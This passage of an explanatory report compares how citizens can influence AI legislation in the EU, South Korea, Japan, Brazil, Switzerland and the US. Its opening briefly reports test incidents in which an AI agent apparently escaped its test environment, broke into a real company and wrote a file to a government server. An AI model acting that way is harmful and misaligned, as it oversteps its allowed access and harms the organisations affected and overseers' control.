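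If it does open a case, the outcome will depend largely on one exemption. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a model on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Some lawyers therefore think that the AI Office cannot act on them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act gives that view some support, because it requires developers of the most capable models to deal with systemic risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as its use. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. An agent that accidentally escapes a test and breaks into a real company does not meet that definition.

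A court may have to decide whether the EU's law applies to a model that a company is still testing in private. If the lawyers are right, it does not, and the law has the same weakness as Alex Sobel's shutdown clause. The companies have a further argument if no European organisation was harmed, and the Commission has asked them whether any was.

Even so, the requests show what a legal power adds. In May, the Commission wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find and exploit security flaws. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier could say only that the Commission would get access "if needed" once its powers began in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). British ministers, who have no date for gaining similar powers, spent weeks that autumn negotiating to keep the access they had.

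### MEPs question Anthropic

MEPs have had less success in questioning a developer. In the spring Anthropic turned down an invitation to discuss its Mythos model with them, reportedly because it came at short notice. On 6 May the Parliament's internal market committee questioned officials instead. Members told the officials that EU rules were inadequate for such models and demanded urgent action, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. In a full Parliament debate two weeks later, the main political groups called for investment in European alternatives.

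The committee got its hearing with Anthropic on 14 July. SC Media's *European lawmakers criticize Anthropic for AI policy hearing representation*, drawing on *Politico*, calls it the first in Brussels on the risks of advanced AI. Members had asked for Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy. Anthropic instead sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff who had joined in April and does not make company policy. British MPs, by contrast, would later question heads of policy who do not build the models.

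The hearing was dominated by a US government decision in June that had temporarily required Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its Mythos and Fable models. White, in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, reports that Dirk Gotink, a Dutch conservative, took this as proof that the transatlantic partnership was less solid than Europeans had thought. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked what Anthropic was doing to keep Europeans safe and to stop anyone from using the model as a weapon "for geopolitical gain". Greenberg said the company would work with the US government on a more predictable arrangement. He also described its programme for finding software flaws, which then included about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Van Sparrentak concluded that "Anthropic doesn't care about Europe".

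The Parliament cannot compel a company to send anyone to a hearing. Its main sanction is to withdraw the access passes of the company's lobbyists, as it did to Monsanto in 2017 and Amazon in 2024 after they declined invitations. The size of the EU market can give companies a stronger reason to attend. Mark Zuckerberg never appeared before the British committee that asked him to testify in 2018, but he came to Brussels that May to take questions from the leaders of the Parliament's political groups. They asked all their questions before he answered any, which let him choose which ones to answer.

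MEPs have more power over the Commission than over AI companies, because the Commission must answer their written questions and sends officials to their committees. An MEP who wants to know what Anthropic's safety tests found may therefore do better to ask the Commission what its AI Office has requested, although the Office must keep companies' trade secrets confidential.

### Which door to knock on

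The 720 MEPs have large constituencies. France elects 81 from national lists, so someone in Lyon can write to any of them, but none represents Lyon in particular. Voters in France, Germany and Spain cannot change the order of candidates on a list, though voters in some other countries can, and Irish voters rank individual candidates. Researchers have run experiments on how MEPs answer citizens' messages.

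For a law on AI, an MEP's committee work usually matters more than where the MEP comes from. The internal market and civil liberties committees led the Parliament's work on both the AI Act and the Omnibus. A letter to a rapporteur or shadow rapporteur is most useful before the committee votes on its amendments. After that, negotiations move to trilogues, which few MEPs attend.

**Petitions to the Parliament.** Anyone who lives in the EU can petition the Parliament, alone or with others, about an EU matter that affects them directly. A committee decides whether the petition is admissible and can hold a hearing, invite the petitioner to speak or ask the Commission to respond. Because the committee cannot propose new laws, a petition works best for someone who thinks a government is breaking an existing one.

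**The European Citizens' Initiative.** Organisers from at least seven countries can ask the Commission to propose a law if they collect a million signatures within a year. The signatures must include a minimum number from each of at least seven countries, ranging from 4,320 in Malta to 69,120 in Germany. The Parliament then holds a hearing, and the Commission has six months to say what it will do and why. It has no duty to propose a law, as the EU's highest court confirmed in 2019. After 1.4 million people signed an initiative against caged farming, the Commission promised in 2021 to propose a law by the end of 2023 but missed that deadline.

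In February 2021, a coalition of digital rights groups began collecting signatures for a European citizens' initiative, Reclaim Your Face, which asked for a ban on biometric mass surveillance, such as cameras that identify everyone who walks past. The EU extended the deadline to August 2022 because of the pandemic. By then about 80,000 people had signed, 8% of the number needed, so the Commission did not have to reply.

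The campaigners had more success with MEPs. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to ban all live facial recognition in public places. National governments wanted exceptions for the police and got them in the trilogues, including for finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks. The Act still bans the practice in most other police work. The petition may have helped by making the subject familiar, but the two years the same groups spent talking to MEPs seem the more likely cause.

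The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about bad administration by EU institutions. She cannot investigate OpenAI or overrule a political decision, and institutions may ignore her recommendations. In November 2025 she found procedural shortcomings in how the Commission had prepared several urgent proposals, including an omnibus on companies' environmental reporting. Parliament still approved that omnibus within weeks. A complaint is more likely to help someone whom the Commission has refused a document.

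**The AI Office.** Since August people have also been able to complain directly to the AI Office. Its complaint tool covers alleged breaches by providers of the AI systems it supervises, which would include a chatbot from the company that built the underlying model. Employees and others who work with a developer have a separate, secure channel for reporting violations, and so do businesses that build on its models. Ordinary citizens have no channel designed for complaints about a model itself. They will rarely have evidence that a developer skipped a safety test, so the whistleblower channel probably matters more for frontier AI.

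The national minister may be the most neglected route for citizens who want to influence EU law. Ministers in the Council have as much say over a law as the Parliament does, and they answer to voters and legislators at home. Germans who disliked their government's paper on foundation models in 2023 could have complained to their member of the Bundestag, whose party might have been in the coalition. Denmark makes this easier than most countries do, because its ministers need the backing of a parliamentary committee before they negotiate on an important EU law. A Dane can therefore write to a committee member before the government has settled its position.

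### Distance and lobbying

Critics argue that this distance from voters helps lobbyists. A large company can pay people to follow every draft, while few people follow a trilogue and hardly any MEP will lose a seat over an amendment on AI.

Lobbyists declare their spending and staff in the EU's transparency register. In October 2025 two groups that campaign against corporate influence, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, added up the entries for the digital industry. They counted 733 companies and associations. Together these spent €151 million a year, a third more than in 2023, and employed the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, which is more than the number of MEPs. Meta alone declared €10 million. In 2023, when the trilogues on the AI Act began, Corporate Europe Observatory found that about 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI were with industry.

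These figures measure how much companies spend on lobbying, not how much influence they have. Companies declare the sums themselves, and the money also pays for lobbying on privacy, competition and other digital law. The evidence on particular cases is better. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials, in a document that *Time* magazine later published, that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. The final Act does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves. France's position in 2023 was close to Mistral's interests. We can't be sure that either company changed anyone's mind, since officials had their own reasons to agree.

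The EU still passed the broadest binding AI law, while British MPs, who meet their constituents in person, have passed no law on frontier AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act. He took the remark back within days, and OpenAI later signed the code of practice. The EU's market was large enough that lawmakers had reason to doubt that OpenAI would leave.

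Both sides have a point, because lobbying can weaken a law without stopping it. But if money alone decided, the duties on frontier developers should have been cut first, since the biggest American technology companies are among the biggest spenders. The Omnibus left those duties unchanged and postponed the rules on high-risk systems, which affect thousands of European employers, banks and manufacturers. This was partly because the standards for high-risk systems were late, while the code of practice for frontier models had been ready for a year. Domestic politics probably mattered too. A German machinery maker can complain to a German minister who votes in the Council, and the Omnibus relieved machinery makers of overlapping requirements. OpenAI has no home government in the Council, but Mistral does, and it was also in 2023 that the rules on general-purpose models came closest to being dropped.

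## Four other designs: South Korea, Japan, Brazil and Switzerland

In December 2024, South Korea passed the world's second comprehensive AI law, after the European Union's, as the law firm Shin & Kim noted in *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024). Japan passed a much lighter law five months later. Brazil's Congress has had a bill since 2023, and Switzerland's government is still preparing one.

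As in the United States, voters in South Korea and Brazil elect the president separately from the legislature, so legislators can vote down a president's bill without bringing down the government. But unlike an American president, both presidents can introduce bills. Legislators in both countries can also become ministers without giving up their seats, so a president can offer them ministerial posts to win their votes, much as a British prime minister does.

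### South Korea

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT had one of its agencies draft an AI law, and members of the National Assembly then introduced eleven bills. Park (2026), a legal scholar who has argued publicly for changes to the law, describes the process in *Challenges in Korea's AI Framework Act*. A committee merged the bills in February 2023. Rights groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected to the bills' principle of "allow first, regulate later", and the merged bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in 2024.

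The next Assembly dropped that principle, merged 19 new bills and passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, twelve days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol. The vote was 260 to 1, according to ZDNet Korea, a technology news site. The chairman of the judiciary committee, which checks bills before the final vote, conceded that parts of the law might be unfinished but wanted it to go ahead "with the passenger doors open".

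The Assembly can change any bill ministers send it. The government's handbook on lawmaking, 법제처's *2026년도 법제업무편람* (2026), notes that members rarely pass a government bill unchanged. But they may know less about the subject than the ministry does. The committee responsible for AI also handles broadcasting, and Park counts eleven former journalists among its twenty members but only three people with a background in science or technology.

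**What developers must do.** The Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Its safety duties cover an AI system that meets three tests:

- its developer used at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train it, ten times the EU's threshold;
- it uses state-of-the-art technology;
- it could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the ministry. Park found that no Korean model had reached the threshold by early 2026, while a few American ones probably had. So for now these duties fall on foreign companies, the larger of which must appoint a representative in South Korea.

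The maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$20,000. The EU's maximum is at least €15 million. For a breach of the safety duties, the ministry can fine a company only if it has ignored an order. A frontier developer would worry much more about the order, which can require it to stop or correct the breach.

The ministry is deferring even that fine, along with investigations, for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the US International Trade Administration. In late August the detailed rules on the safety duties were still a draft. They would require a developer to report an accident within 24 hours of learning of it, describe its first response within seven more days, and explain the cause and how it will prevent a repeat within 15 days of the first report. BSA, the software industry's lobby, whose members include OpenAI and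 Microsoft, asked the ministry to wait until it had finished revising the Act itself (*「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026)).

BSA also complained that the Korean draft defines an accident too vaguely, and the complaint has some merit. The draft defines an accident by harm to life, safety, basic rights or the public. OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and although a 24-hour rule would seem to forbid such a delay, a company could argue that an agent that wrote one test file to a government server had harmed nobody.

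The Act also covers "high-impact" uses such as hiring, lending and medical devices, but it mostly protects "users". Under the ministry's guidelines, a company that buys recruitment software is a user, but its job applicants are not. Park thinks such a law should mainly protect the applicants, since they are the ones a bad system would hurt.

**What may change.** Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members introduced nine bills to amend the Act. One, from the conservative opposition, would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety (안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). Members and ministers have proposed 477 bills that mention AI since the Assembly's term began in mid-2024, compared with 170 in the whole previous four-year term (김 (2026), *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). In response, according to the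 same report, the government's AI strategy committee decided on 6 November that ministries should amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, except in defence. A South Korean who wants stricter rules for frontier developers will probably get further with an amendment than with a separate bill.

**What a citizen can do.** A petition that gains 50,000 supporters within 30 days, about one South Korean in a thousand, goes to the responsible committee of the National Assembly. Campaigns often reach that number. In June 2024, parents reached it with a petition to postpone AI textbooks in schools (Asia Economy's *"Promoting Children's Digital Addiction"... AI Textbook Opposition Petition Surpasses 50,000*). On the day it passed the AI Basic Act, the Assembly also voted to reclassify the textbooks as optional material. The acting president vetoed that bill, and the Assembly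 passed it again in August 2025, after a presidential election. The petitioners got more than they had asked for, but the Assembly's majority party and the teachers' unions already disliked the textbooks.

A committee can also leave a petition untouched until the Assembly's term ends, and committees often do. In 2020, a petition to abolish the gender equality ministry gathered the 100,000 signatures then required in four days, as Kim reported at the time, but the ministry still exists. A better example of public influence on AI law is rights groups' campaign against "allow first, regulate later". They issued statements and held press conferences, and an official human rights body supported them, but they did not get the European-style bans they also wanted.

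### Japan

In Japan, the government decides most of an AI bill's content before the Diet, the national parliament, sees it. The Cabinet Office drafted the AI Promotion Act after a panel of experts advised ministers to rely on existing laws and voluntary action where possible. The public had about four weeks to comment on the panel's draft report. The Diet passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect that September.

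The Act gives developers few duties. Article 7 requires companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with government policy, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing. Under Article 16, the government investigates cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and gives companies guidance and advice. Ministers said they could also publish the names of companies that behave badly. This may work on large Japanese firms, which rarely defy a ministry in public, but it seems less likely to influence a developer in San Francisco. Other laws, such as those on privacy, copyright and defamation, still apply to AI.

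Japan came closer to a frontier AI law than its 2025 Act suggests. In February 2024 a working group of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), which has governed for most of the past seventy years, published an outline of such a law. It would have let the government designate the developers of the most capable models, require them to test for dangerous capabilities and report to the state, and fine those that did not comply. The Act kept little of this.

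The outline came from a party body because such bodies shape much of Japanese law. Before the cabinet approves a bill, the LDP examines it in policy divisions that roughly match the ministries. Officials explain the draft, industry groups give their views, and any of the party's members of parliament can attend and object. The bill then goes to the party's policy council and its General Council, which by custom decides unanimously. Once the General Council has agreed, the party expects its members to vote for the bill, and ministers are reluctant to renegotiate it in the Diet. An LDP backbencher therefore has more influence over a draft than a British backbencher usually does, but uses it early and in private.

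The opposition matters more when the government lacks a majority, as it did in the lower house in 2025. Ministers needed votes from other parties to pass the AI Promotion Act, and most of the opposition supported it. The Diet's main additions were nonbinding resolutions asking the government to take care over matters such as sexual deepfakes. The LDP won a large majority in the lower house in February 2026, so its internal committees have regained much of their importance.

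Anyone living in Japan, including children and foreigners, may petition the Diet, and one signature is enough. But the Diet Act requires a member of the relevant house to present the petition. A committee examines it, and if the house adopts it and thinks the cabinet should act, the cabinet must report each year on what it has done. In practice, committees tend to adopt only petitions that no party opposes, and leave most of the others undecided when the session ends.

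A Diet member who agrees to present a petition has not promised to support it, but the conversation may be worth more than the petition, because the member may sit in a party division. The best time to write to an LDP member about a new AI law is before the division meets. By the time a bill reaches the Diet, it is usually too late to petition the committee to rewrite it. Ministries must also invite public comments on most draft regulations.

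### Brazil

Brazil's main AI bill began as a draft by a committee of 18 jurists, which the Senate appointed in 2022. The committee held public hearings, invited written contributions and produced a report of more than 900 pages. Rodrigo Pacheco, then the Senate's president, turned the draft into Bill 2338/2023. A temporary committee of senators held more hearings and approved a new version on 5 December 2024. Zanatta and Rielli (2024) examined that version in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* before the full Senate passed it unanimously on 10 December.

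The Senate's text would ban systems of "excessive risk", such as autonomous weapons, and set strict rules for high-risk ones, such as those used in medical diagnosis. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models would have to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company could face a fine of up to 50 million reais, about US$9 million, for each breach.

Industry lobbied hard while the text was in committee, and senators postponed their vote several times. The senators removed social media algorithms from the list of high-risk systems, a controversial change that suited the large platforms. The electronics manufacturers' association says the bill also incorporated its comments (Abinee's *Brazilian Senate approves AI framework bill*). Musicians, including the singer Marisa Monte, also campaigned successfully for a chapter on copyright. The Senate's text would make developers disclose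 the protected works they train on and pay the owners. Concessions to both the platforms and the musicians help explain why no senator voted against the bill.

It has been stuck in the Chamber of Deputies ever since. The Chamber set up a special committee in 2025. The committee's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, agreed with the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, to present his report on 19 May 2026 for a vote eight days later, but neither happened. In *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), the law firm TozziniFreire attributes the delay to political deadlock, disputed provisions and the October elections. In late August the Chamber still had no date for a vote.

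Brazil's fragmented party system makes such delays more likely. In 2022 President Lula's party won fewer than 70 of the Chamber's 513 seats, so his government has had to assemble a majority from many parties, often bill by bill. He cannot replace a slow rapporteur, and Motta decides what the Chamber votes on. The president can issue a provisional measure, a decree with the force of law, but it expires unless Congress approves it within about four months. In February 2026 the Chamber approved tax breaks for data centres on the day such a measure was due to expire, which left the Senate until midnight to vote (Lokmat Times' *Brazilian Chamber approves special tax regime for Data Centres* (2026)).

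The AI bill also raised a separation-of-powers problem, because under Brazil's constitution only the president can propose bills that reorganise federal agencies. A court could therefore strike down a regulator created by senators. To avoid this, the government sent Congress a companion bill in December 2025 that would make the data protection authority, ANPD, the coordinator of AI regulation, and Congress must now pass both.

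The main bill should at least survive into the next Congress. The Chamber shelves most unfinished bills when its term ends in early 2027, but its rules exempt bills that come from the Senate, like this one. The special committee ends with the term, so the new deputies will probably have to appoint another. If they amend the bill, it returns to the Senate for a final decision. The president can then veto all or part of it, but Congress can override him with an absolute majority of each house, which is easier than the two-thirds that the US Congress needs.

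**What developers must do.** For now, developers have to follow older laws. In July 2024 ANPD ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' public posts and threatened daily fines. It lifted the ban eight weeks later, after the company agreed to tell users about the training and make it easier to object. Professional bodies are also writing their own rules. Since August 2026 the Federal Council of Medicine has barred AI systems from giving a diagnosis directly to a patient, TozziniFreire reports. None of these rules requires anyone to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

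**What a citizen can do.** Brazilians can complain to ANPD about the use of their personal data, and they can write to any deputy from their state. São Paulo has 70 deputies, but the AI bill's rapporteur, a deputy from Paraíba, has far more influence over the bill than any of them. Charities and campaign groups wrote an open letter, published by Transparência Brasil, demanding that the Chamber be more transparent and give civil society a larger role in the debate. The letter suggests that they felt less welcome there than in the Senate.

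The Brazilian Senate's website lets people vote for or against any bill before it, but the result isn't binding. If an idea posted there gets 20,000 supporters within four months, it goes to a committee, which can turn it into a bill.

Citizens can also propose a law if 1% of the electorate signs it, which means more than 1.5 million people from at least five states. Congress can amend such a bill, reject it or leave it without a vote. In 2010 it passed one that barred politicians with certain convictions from standing for office, after a campaign with the Catholic Church's backing and heavy press coverage. A campaign on AI would have trouble collecting 1.5 million signatures, and even with them it would need Motta or his successor to schedule a vote.

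### Switzerland

Switzerland has no AI law. In February 2025 its government, the Federal Council, decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, amend existing laws where the convention requires it, and otherwise regulate sector by sector. It decided against copying the EU's AI Act. It told the justice ministry to have a draft ready for public consultation by the end of 2026.

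The convention deals mainly with how public authorities use AI, and leaves each country considerable freedom in how it regulates private companies. It also largely exempts research and development, so the Swiss plan is unlikely to give anyone power over a frontier model in training, even though Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all have research offices in Zurich. Developers must still obey Swiss data protection law, which applies to AI as it does to other software.

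**What a citizen can do.** The consultation is open to everyone, but the Swiss also have two ways to force a vote.

Swiss voters can stop a law by referendum. If 50,000 of them, about 1% of the electorate, sign a petition within 100 days of the law's publication, it goes to a national vote and fails if most voters reject it. Digital laws have already faced such votes. In March 2021, 64% of voters rejected an electronic identity card that private companies would have issued. The government then wrote a new law in which the state issues the card. Opponents collected enough signatures to force another vote, and it passed in September 2025 with 50.4%.

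Voters settled the main principle of the second law, though they did not draft it. Campaigners who think AI rules are too weak could use a referendum in the same way, as could companies that find them too strict. Parliament consults widely, partly so that no group able to collect 50,000 signatures is angry enough to force a referendum.

An initiative lets voters propose something new, but only as an amendment to the constitution, and it needs 100,000 signatures within 18 months. Parliament may recommend rejection or offer a counter-proposal, but it cannot prevent the vote unless the text breaks formal rules or fundamental international law. An initiative passes if it wins a majority of voters and a majority of the 26 cantons, or states, and about one in ten does.

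The requirement for a majority of cantons can decide the result. In November 2020, after a large campaign by charities and churches, 50.7% of voters supported an initiative to make Swiss companies liable for human rights abuses by their subsidiaries abroad, but it failed because most cantons voted no. An initiative to make AI developers liable would face much the same opponents and need the same two majorities.

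An initiative would also be slow. After the 18 months for collecting signatures, the government and parliament have 30 months to consider the text, and the government then has another ten to hold the vote, nearly five years in all. An initiative launched in 2026 over that year's AI models could well come to a vote in 2031. If voters approve the amendment, parliament must still pass a law to carry it out, and it has sometimes softened the result, as it did after voters approved immigration quotas in 2014.

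Switzerland has not yet held a national vote on frontier AI, but its cantons have gone further on related subjects. In 2023, Geneva's voters added a right to "digital integrity" to the cantonal constitution, with 94% in favour. In 2024, the Pirate Party collected enough signatures in Zurich for an initiative that included a right not to be judged by a machine. Such a right can bind a canton's tax office or police force, but it would do little to constrain a company that trains models elsewhere.

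### A decision or a hearing

| Country | What a citizen can start | Support needed | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Referendum on a new law | 50,000 in 100 days | A binding national vote |
| Switzerland | Initiative to change the constitution | 100,000 in 18 months | A binding national vote |
| South Korea | Petition to the Assembly | 50,000 in 30 days | A committee receives it |
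| Brazil | A bill proposed by citizens | 1% of the electorate | Congress receives it |
| Japan | Petition to the Diet | One person and a member | A committee receives it |

Of these four countries, only Switzerland lets citizens force a decision, which Americans can't do at the federal level. But the Swiss could block an AI law more easily than they could pass one. A referendum takes half as many signatures as an initiative, doesn't require a majority of the cantons, and is over within months. People who want binding rules on frontier AI would need an initiative, and a developer could choose not to operate in a country of nine million people.

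A South Korean petition isn't binding, but it may do more this winter for someone worried about frontier AI. South Korea already has a law that imposes safety duties, a ministry that is revising it, and a committee with amendments pending. If 50,000 people petition for one of those amendments within a month, members already inclined to support it have a reason to consider it sooner. In Brazil and Japan, too, citizens do best by finding the few legislators responsible for the text at the time. In Brazil that is Ribeiro or whoever succeeds him, and in Japan it is the members of an LDP policy division.

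## How calling members of Congress works and what it achieves

Americans cannot force Congress to vote on AI, so campaign groups ask them to phone their members of Congress. In September 2026 5 Calls, a non-profit that supplies scripts and phone numbers, published *Demand Federal Regulation of AI*, which lets callers choose from six requests, including support for a ban on superintelligence and hearings on AI systems that have escaped their safeguards. Experiments suggest that calls and emails can change legislators' votes, but the main ones took place in state legislatures, where members hear from far fewer people.

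### From the phone to the member

An intern or junior staffer usually answers the phone and takes the caller's name, address and reason for calling. "It's me entering their info into a database", one staffer said in The Fulcrum, a news site about American democracy. The address shows whether the caller lives in the district or state, which is why 5 Calls tells people who reach voicemail to leave their full street address so that the office will count the call.

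Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes (2018), in *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, interviewed 18 senior staffers about how their offices handle messages from constituents. Offices generally log every call, email, letter and fax, sort them by issue and count how many people are for and against a bill, as they did in 2017 when Republicans tried to repeal President Obama's health law. Staff often include the count when they advise the member how to vote. At weekly meetings they also tell the member which issues constituents have raised most, which can affect what the office works on.

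By then, a five-minute call is often just one more tally mark for or against a bill. A caller who names a bill and takes a side is therefore easier to count than one who says AI is dangerous. Only two of the six requests in the 5 Calls script mention a specific bill.

Congressional offices have little time for constituents' calls. A House member may employ up to 18 permanent full-time staff to serve a district of about 760,000 people. Noveck (2025) told a House hearing that Congress lacks the "staff, time, or analytical capacity" to do its job, and that offices can barely answer the phone.

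### Visits, letters, calls and form emails

The Congressional Management Foundation, a non-profit that advises congressional offices, has surveyed their staff since 2004. For its *Communicating with Congress* (2011), 194 managers and mail staff judged how much different kinds of contact would influence a member who had not yet made a firm decision.

| Contact with the Washington office | A lot of influence | Some influence | Total |
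|---|---|---|---|
| Visit from a constituent | 46% | 51% | 97% |
| Contact from someone who represents other constituents | 36% | 60% | 96% |
| Personal letter | 20% | 70% | 90% |
| Personal email | 19% | 69% | 88% |
| Phone call | 14% | 72% | 86% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 8% | 74% | 82% |
| Form email | 1% | 50% | 51% |

Calls did no better than personal letters or emails, despite their reputation among activists. Form emails, which a campaign writes and supporters send unchanged, did much worse. More than half of the staff surveyed believed that most such campaigns send messages without the constituents' knowledge or approval. Citizens' Climate Lobby's *Congressional Management Foundation Resources* repeats another of the foundation's findings, that 70% of staff said fewer than 50 personal emails would get their office's attention. Only 16% said fewer than 50 form emails would make the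 office consider doing what the senders asked.

These figures are based on what staff say, and people who work for an elected politician have a reason to say that constituents matter more than lobbyists. The foundation also trains citizens and advocacy groups to contact Congress, so it has an interest in the answer. The ranking of personal messages above form emails is easier to believe, because it doesn't make anyone look better and an experiment also suggests it. In 2016 researchers asked senior staffers to imagine that their office had received letters about a bill. Staffers were less likely to say they would mention the letters to the member if the letters were similarly worded. They gave 20 letters more weight than two, but gave 200 little more weight than 20.

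A high volume of messages may even count against a campaign. The Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging 'No Longer Works'* reports a political scientist's finding that legislators tend to disregard messages that arrive in bulk because they have become so easy to send. The Council is an association of professional lobbyists, who may welcome that finding.

### How well staff know their constituents

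Calls may matter more because congressional offices often don't know what their constituents think. In the same 2016 survey, Hertel-Fernandez and his colleagues asked chiefs of staff and legislative directors to estimate what share of their constituents supported each of five policies. The researchers compared the answers with estimates of opinion in each district or state, based mainly on a national survey of about 50,000 people.

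Support for background checks on gun sales was at least 73% in every constituency compared, yet 91% of staffers underestimated it. Every Democratic staffer underestimated public support for repealing the health law, and nearly every Republican staffer overestimated it. Staffers whose members faced close elections were generally no more accurate. Only 101 staffers responded, fewer than one in ten of those invited. They resembled congressional staff as a whole in most respects, though Democrats were overrepresented.

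Whom staff listen to seems to be part of the explanation. Staff who had more contact with business and conservative groups, relative to unions and citizens' groups, made larger errors. About 45% of staff had changed their minds about legislation after a group gave money to their member's campaign. The researchers measured this with a list experiment, in which people say how many statements on a list apply to them without saying which, so no one has to admit to a particular statement.

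Calls can correct such errors only if the callers are reasonably typical of constituents. Broockman and Ryan found that citizens prefer to contact legislators of their own party. A Democrat worried about AI is therefore less likely to call a Republican representative, whose office may conclude that few people in the district care about the issue.

### Three experiments in state legislatures

Daniel Bergan, now at Michigan State University, worked with groups that wanted a New Hampshire law on smoke-free workplaces. He chose at random which legislators would receive emails from the bill's supporters, and published the results in 2009. According to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay that reviews the evidence for campaigners, the emails raised support by 20 percentage points, although each legislator received only about three. Three emails may be a lot for these legislators, who each represent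 only about 3,000 people.

In 2011 Bergan and Rick Cole tested phone calls in support of a Michigan bill requiring schools to have a policy against bullying. A consulting firm called constituents, described the bill and offered to connect them to their legislator immediately. The researchers randomly assigned legislators to receive about 22, 33 or 65 of these calls, or none. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those assigned none.

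Sixty-five calls worked no better than 22. But Michigan has only 148 legislators, and dividing them into four groups leaves too few in each to detect a modest difference. Bergan cautions that the bill got little press coverage and the parties had no clear positions on it. He expects calls to have less effect on a well-known or partisan issue. The bill passed comfortably, so the calls changed some votes but did not decide the result.

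**District opinion in New Mexico.** In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) gave legislators poll results instead of asking constituents to contact them. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals in the summer of 2008, then sent a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted.

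A later reanalysis suggested that the information had also spread to like-minded colleagues, making the total effect nearly twice as large. Coppock (2016), in *Information Spillovers*, withdrew that conclusion after finding an error in his code. The study therefore gives campaigners no good evidence that persuading one member will influence others.

*Writing Your Representatives* cites four field experiments in two state legislatures in which meetings with professional lobbyists had no significant effect on legislators' positions. Lobbyists say their influence comes from relationships built over years, and experiments with one or two meetings would not test that.

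These results come from state legislatures and don't show how a member of Congress would respond. A crude way to adjust for this is to scale the contacts by population. Three emails in New Hampshire came from about one constituent in a thousand, which would be roughly 760 people in a US House district. Michigan's state House districts had about 90,000 residents, so 22 calls there would correspond to nearly 190 in a US House district. A campaign could achieve that number, but the calls would compete with many other contacts. The essay cites figures of 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week for a typical member of Congress in 2013, and suggests that the number has probably doubled since.

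The essay also estimates how many messages it takes to change the outcome of a vote. It assumes smaller effects than the two Bergan experiments found, and uses past votes to estimate how often a shift of that size would change the result. For Congress, it then adjusts for the country's larger population and the extra attention Congress gets. The central estimate is 17,000 messages for Michigan's legislature and 2.2 million for Congress, but the range for Congress is 810,000 to 17 million. These figures are also averages, so they don't reflect how close a particular vote will be, which is what a campaigner most needs to know.

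### The Senate vote of July 2025

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. The House had passed a ten-year ban, and the Senate's version made it a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a five-year compromise with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, but then abandoned the deal and moved to delete the ban.

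*Writing Your Representatives* reports that PauseAI US, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, urged its newsletter readers to act against the ban. The appeal is evidence that campaigners tried to generate messages, but it doesn't show how many arrived or what senators thought of them.

Powerful people opposed the ban too. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors had written to Congress against it. The ban would have kept attorneys general from enforcing state AI laws and governors from signing them, and senators have to work with both. Child-safety groups also objected, as did musicians, who have influence in Tennessee and had won a law there against AI imitations of their voices.

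The lopsided result is weak evidence of who was persuaded, because even Cruz voted to delete the ban once the compromise had collapsed and there was little point in defending it. If calls made a difference, it was probably in the days before, when Blackburn and a few other Republicans were still deciding. A voter in Nashville could have mattered more that week than thousands of voters in California, whose senators already opposed the ban.

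### The autumn of 2026

AI became a much bigger political issue in the autumn of 2026, but Congress could seldom act on a constituent's call. By 18 September the House had left Washington until after the November elections, despite growing demands for action (McDaniel 2026, *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI*). Members were campaigning in their districts, so it was a better time to meet one than to phone Washington about a bill.

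That month, 5 Calls placed AI regulation near the top of its list of 52 issues and had a separate script for the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill meant to ensure that companies can restrain their systems in an emergency. The list shows what the organisers thought important. An app's count of calls would also come from campaigners, and would rely on users to report whether they got through. Congressional offices have better numbers in their databases but rarely publish them, and the Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress.

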